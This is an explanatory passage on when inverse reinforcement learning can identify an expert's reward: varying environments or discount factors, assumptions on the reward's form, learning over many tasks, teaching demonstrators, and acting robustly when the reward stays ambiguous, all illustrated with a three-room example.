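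The environments also need to differ substantially. Suppose a2 leads to B with probability p in the second environment. Subtracting the gap in that environment, A − pB − (1 − p)C, from the original gap leaves (p − ½)(B − C). With 1,700 recorded choices in each environment, the standard error of the estimate of B − C is about 0.04 if p = 1, but about 1.4 if p = 0.51. The true difference is 1, so the second estimate is nearly useless. Cao and colleagues make the same point using the singular values of the linear system, which measure how much it amplifies errors in the estimated policies.

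### A second discount factor

Changing the discount factor can help identify the reward in the same way as changing the environment, because it changes how much later rewards count. Suppose one option gives a reward of p immediately and q one step later, while the alternative gives no reward. The first option's value is p + γq. If a Boltzmann expert's choices show that this value is 0.5 when γ = 0.5 and 0.1 when γ = 0.9, subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.4q = −0.4, so q = −1 and p = 1.

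The supplement to *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests whether seeing an expert's policy under a second discount factor, γ, identifies the reward. The test uses a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, and the learner searched for a reward from six random starting points. When the learner had only the policy for γ = 0.95, every search found a reward that reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none found the true reward. When it also had the policy for γ = 0.25, every search came close to the true reward, apart from a constant. The learner knew both policies and all the transition probabilities exactly, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method works with limited data.

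In the three-room example, a second discount factor gives no new information about the reward. Each room's reward stays constant forever, so changing γ multiplies the value of every room by the same number. With γ = 0.9, the gap becomes 9 × (A − ½(B + C)), which involves the same combination of rewards as before. Cao and colleagues' general theorem still requires the condition on w and w̃. They prove that changing the discount factor is always enough only for a special class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards.

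It may be hard to find two people who differ in patience but want exactly the same things. If they want different things, the learner will attribute the differences in their behaviour to patience and infer a reward that neither of them has.

### Assumptions about the form of the reward

One environment can be enough if the learner knows more about the reward, for example that it depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward is identifiable up to a constant unless one can assign the states numbers that are not all equal such that, in every state, all actions lead to the same expected number. The original three-room environment allows such an assignment, so the reward is not identifiable there. If B gets 1, C gets −1 and the other states get 0, both actions at the start lead to 0 on average.

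A deadline can also help if the reward stays the same over time and the learner knows the value of the final state. With one step left, the expert can collect only the reward p, but with two steps left it can collect both p and q. The learner can therefore separate immediate rewards from later ones by comparing the expert's behaviour at different times. Cao and colleagues require that different action sequences divide the expert's expected time among the states in as many independent ways as there are states. The three-room example has four states but only two independent divisions, because an agent's expected time in B can never exceed its expected time in C.

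*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) allows the reward to change at any time step. This makes the ambiguity much worse, because each step has its own free value function. The paper proposes two assumptions to reduce the ambiguity.

The first assumption is that the reward rarely changes. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the deadline and finds the longest final stretch that a constant reward can explain. It then starts a new stretch and repeats the process until it reaches the beginning. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. Making each stretch as long as possible can't force an extra change elsewhere, because any reward that explains a stretch also explains every part of it. They also prove that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

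Assuming the fewest reward changes may not identify a unique reward, however, because the algorithm picks any reward that explains a stretch of behavior. In the original three-room example, the rewards (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) both explain the expert's behavior with no changes, so the assumption doesn't favor either one. An observer could still use the assumption to detect when a person's goals changed, even if it doesn't show what they changed to.

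The second assumption is that the reward at each time is a weighted sum of the same few unknown features. Shehab and colleagues turn the search for the smallest number of features into minimising the rank of a matrix, for which good approximate methods exist. This assumption suits an expert whose priorities shift among a few lasting concerns.

Economists face a closely related problem in dynamic discrete choice, which infers people's preferences from sequences of decisions. Cao and colleagues note that Magnac and Thesmar found a result similar to theirs in 2002. A common approach in that field is to set the reward for one reference action to zero in every state. If a1 is the reference action, the formula for R becomes

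v(x) = γE[v(y)] − λ log π(a1 | x).

This equation has exactly one solution, so the reward becomes identifiable. But a poor choice of reference can give the wrong reward. In the three-room example, suppose the expert has the same two actions inside each room. Both keep it in that room, so it takes them equally often. Setting the reward for a1 to zero then gives every room a value of zero and explains the expert's behaviour by a reward of −0.1 for taking a2. If a2 is changed so that it always leads to B, this reward predicts that the expert will still take a1 62% of the time, but the expert actually takes it 12% of the time.

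### Learning over many tasks

Amin and colleagues assume that the person acts optimally. Each choice then reveals less than a Boltzmann expert's would, but the agent can learn from many tasks. The person's own reward depends only on the state and is the same in every task, and each task adds a reward that the agent knows. In their driving example, the known reward is for completing a parallel parking manoeuvre, and the person's own reward covers courtesy, such as not boxing in the cars on either side.

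If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the person's reward by binary search. In the three-room example, measure everything relative to A, so that B is worth 0.4 and C is worth −0.6. The agent knows only that both numbers lie between −1 and 1. It sets up tasks in which the person starts in B or C and can either stay or move to A:

1. With no task reward, the person stays in B and leaves C. So B lies between 0 and 1, and C between −1 and 0.
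2. The agent adds −0.5 to B and 0.5 to C. The person leaves both rooms, since B is now worth −0.1 and C is also worth −0.1. So B lies between 0 and 0.5, and C between −1 and −0.5.
3. The agent continues to halve both ranges.

After seven tasks, the midpoints of the ranges are within 0.01 of the true values. In general, about log₂(1/ε) tasks give an accuracy of ε, however many states there are, because one task can test all the states at once. The agent looks for the amount of known task reward that just offsets the person's own preference. Amin and colleagues say that the same result holds, by a slightly more complex argument, if the agent can change only the environment.

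An agent in the real world usually cannot choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider tasks that arrive in an arbitrary order, even one that an adversary picks. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of candidate weights for d reward features and plans using the weights at its centre. If the resulting policy falls short of optimal by more than ε, the person demonstrates an optimal policy.

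Under the weights at the centre, the agent's policy was at least as good as the demonstrated one. Under the true weights, the demonstrated policy is better by more than ε. The true weights must therefore lie on a known side of a plane through the centre, so the agent can discard the other half of the ellipsoid. It then encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible new ellipsoid. Every mistake shrinks the volume by at least a fixed factor, which limits the total number of mistakes to

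2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε).

With ten features and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes over any number of tasks. It uses returns and features scaled so that they don't grow with the length of a task. Amin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case.

The bound doesn't guarantee that the agent ever identifies the reward. If no task offers a sure route to B, the agent may never learn how much B is worth, but it also won't need that value. Even an agent that can set the task rewards freely can't find B − C if it is confined to the original three-room environment, because every policy there spends equal expected time in B and C.

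The person can demonstrate a single run instead of a complete policy. The run starts from the state where the agent went wrong, since a run from the usual starting point might never reach that state. The agent then has to average over batches of runs, which raises the bound by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

The method counts mistakes but doesn't limit how bad they can be, so it suits tasks where people can tolerate errors while the agent learns. It also relies on someone noticing each mistake. Amin and colleagues suggest that a suboptimal policy shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't notice that it is suboptimal. This seems reasonable for matters of taste, but less so for driving, where a person may not notice that a car follows too closely until it crashes.

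### Demonstrators who teach

So far, the expert has behaved as it would if nobody were watching. Cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, puts a person and an agent in the same environment and lets the person act partly to inform the agent. Amin and colleagues object that this framework considers only one environment and so leaves the reward ambiguous.

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, model how a teacher might choose a demonstration. The teacher imagines an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is an ordinary Boltzmann expert and uses Bayes' theorem to infer the reward. The teacher then picks a trajectory j with probability proportional to

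P(R | j)^κ,

where P(R | j) is the probability that the observer would give to the true reward R, and κ measures how strongly the teacher prefers informative trajectories. If two routes to a goal are equally short, this teacher tends to pick the one that someone with a different goal would be less likely to take.

Such a teacher can make an existing difference between rewards clearer but can't separate rewards under which an ordinary expert behaves identically, such as (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1) in the original three-room environment. The imagined observer gives both rewards the same probability after any demonstration, so the teacher has no reason to act differently under one than under the other. The teacher and the learner could agree beforehand that taking a2 twice means "I prefer B", but then the agreement would identify the reward, and the teacher could just as well state the preference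 in words.

Ho and colleagues tested the model on people recruited online. In one experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals, either to collect a reward or to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people entered from the more informative direction. Those showing a partner the reward's location entered from that direction an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those collecting the reward.

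In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. People who were teaching visited a wider variety of safe tiles and often went back and forth between them. They revisited a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were only doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm that assumed ordinary behaviour learned more accurate rewards from the teachers' paths.

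The researchers helped that algorithm by requiring the reward for every tile except the goal to be zero or negative. Without this limit, a learner could treat a teacher's detour over orange tiles as evidence that orange tiles have a positive reward. Teaching is therefore most useful if the learner treats the demonstrations as teaching, or already has enough information about the reward to rule out such interpretations.

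### Acting on a reward that stays ambiguous

Without further observations, the learner can still choose a reward that suits its task. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) addresses this situation. Shehab and colleagues describe a recent framework for selecting the best reward for a given application, even if that reward doesn't explain the data.

The three-room example shows why it can help to consider how the learned reward will be used. Suppose the learner knows from a Boltzmann expert that A − ½(B + C) = 0.1 and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and must act in the environment where a2 always leads to B. Taking a1 loses at most 0.4 (when B = 1 and C = 0), and taking a2 loses at most 0.6 (when B = 0 and C = 1). An agent that takes a1 60% of the time and a2 40% of the time has an expected loss of at most 0.24, whichever of the remaining rewards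 is true.

Here the learner hasn't identified the reward, and the guarantee comes from the limits on the rewards. If the rewards could lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the worst losses would be 9.9 for a1 and 10.1 for a2, and even the best mixture could lose about 5.
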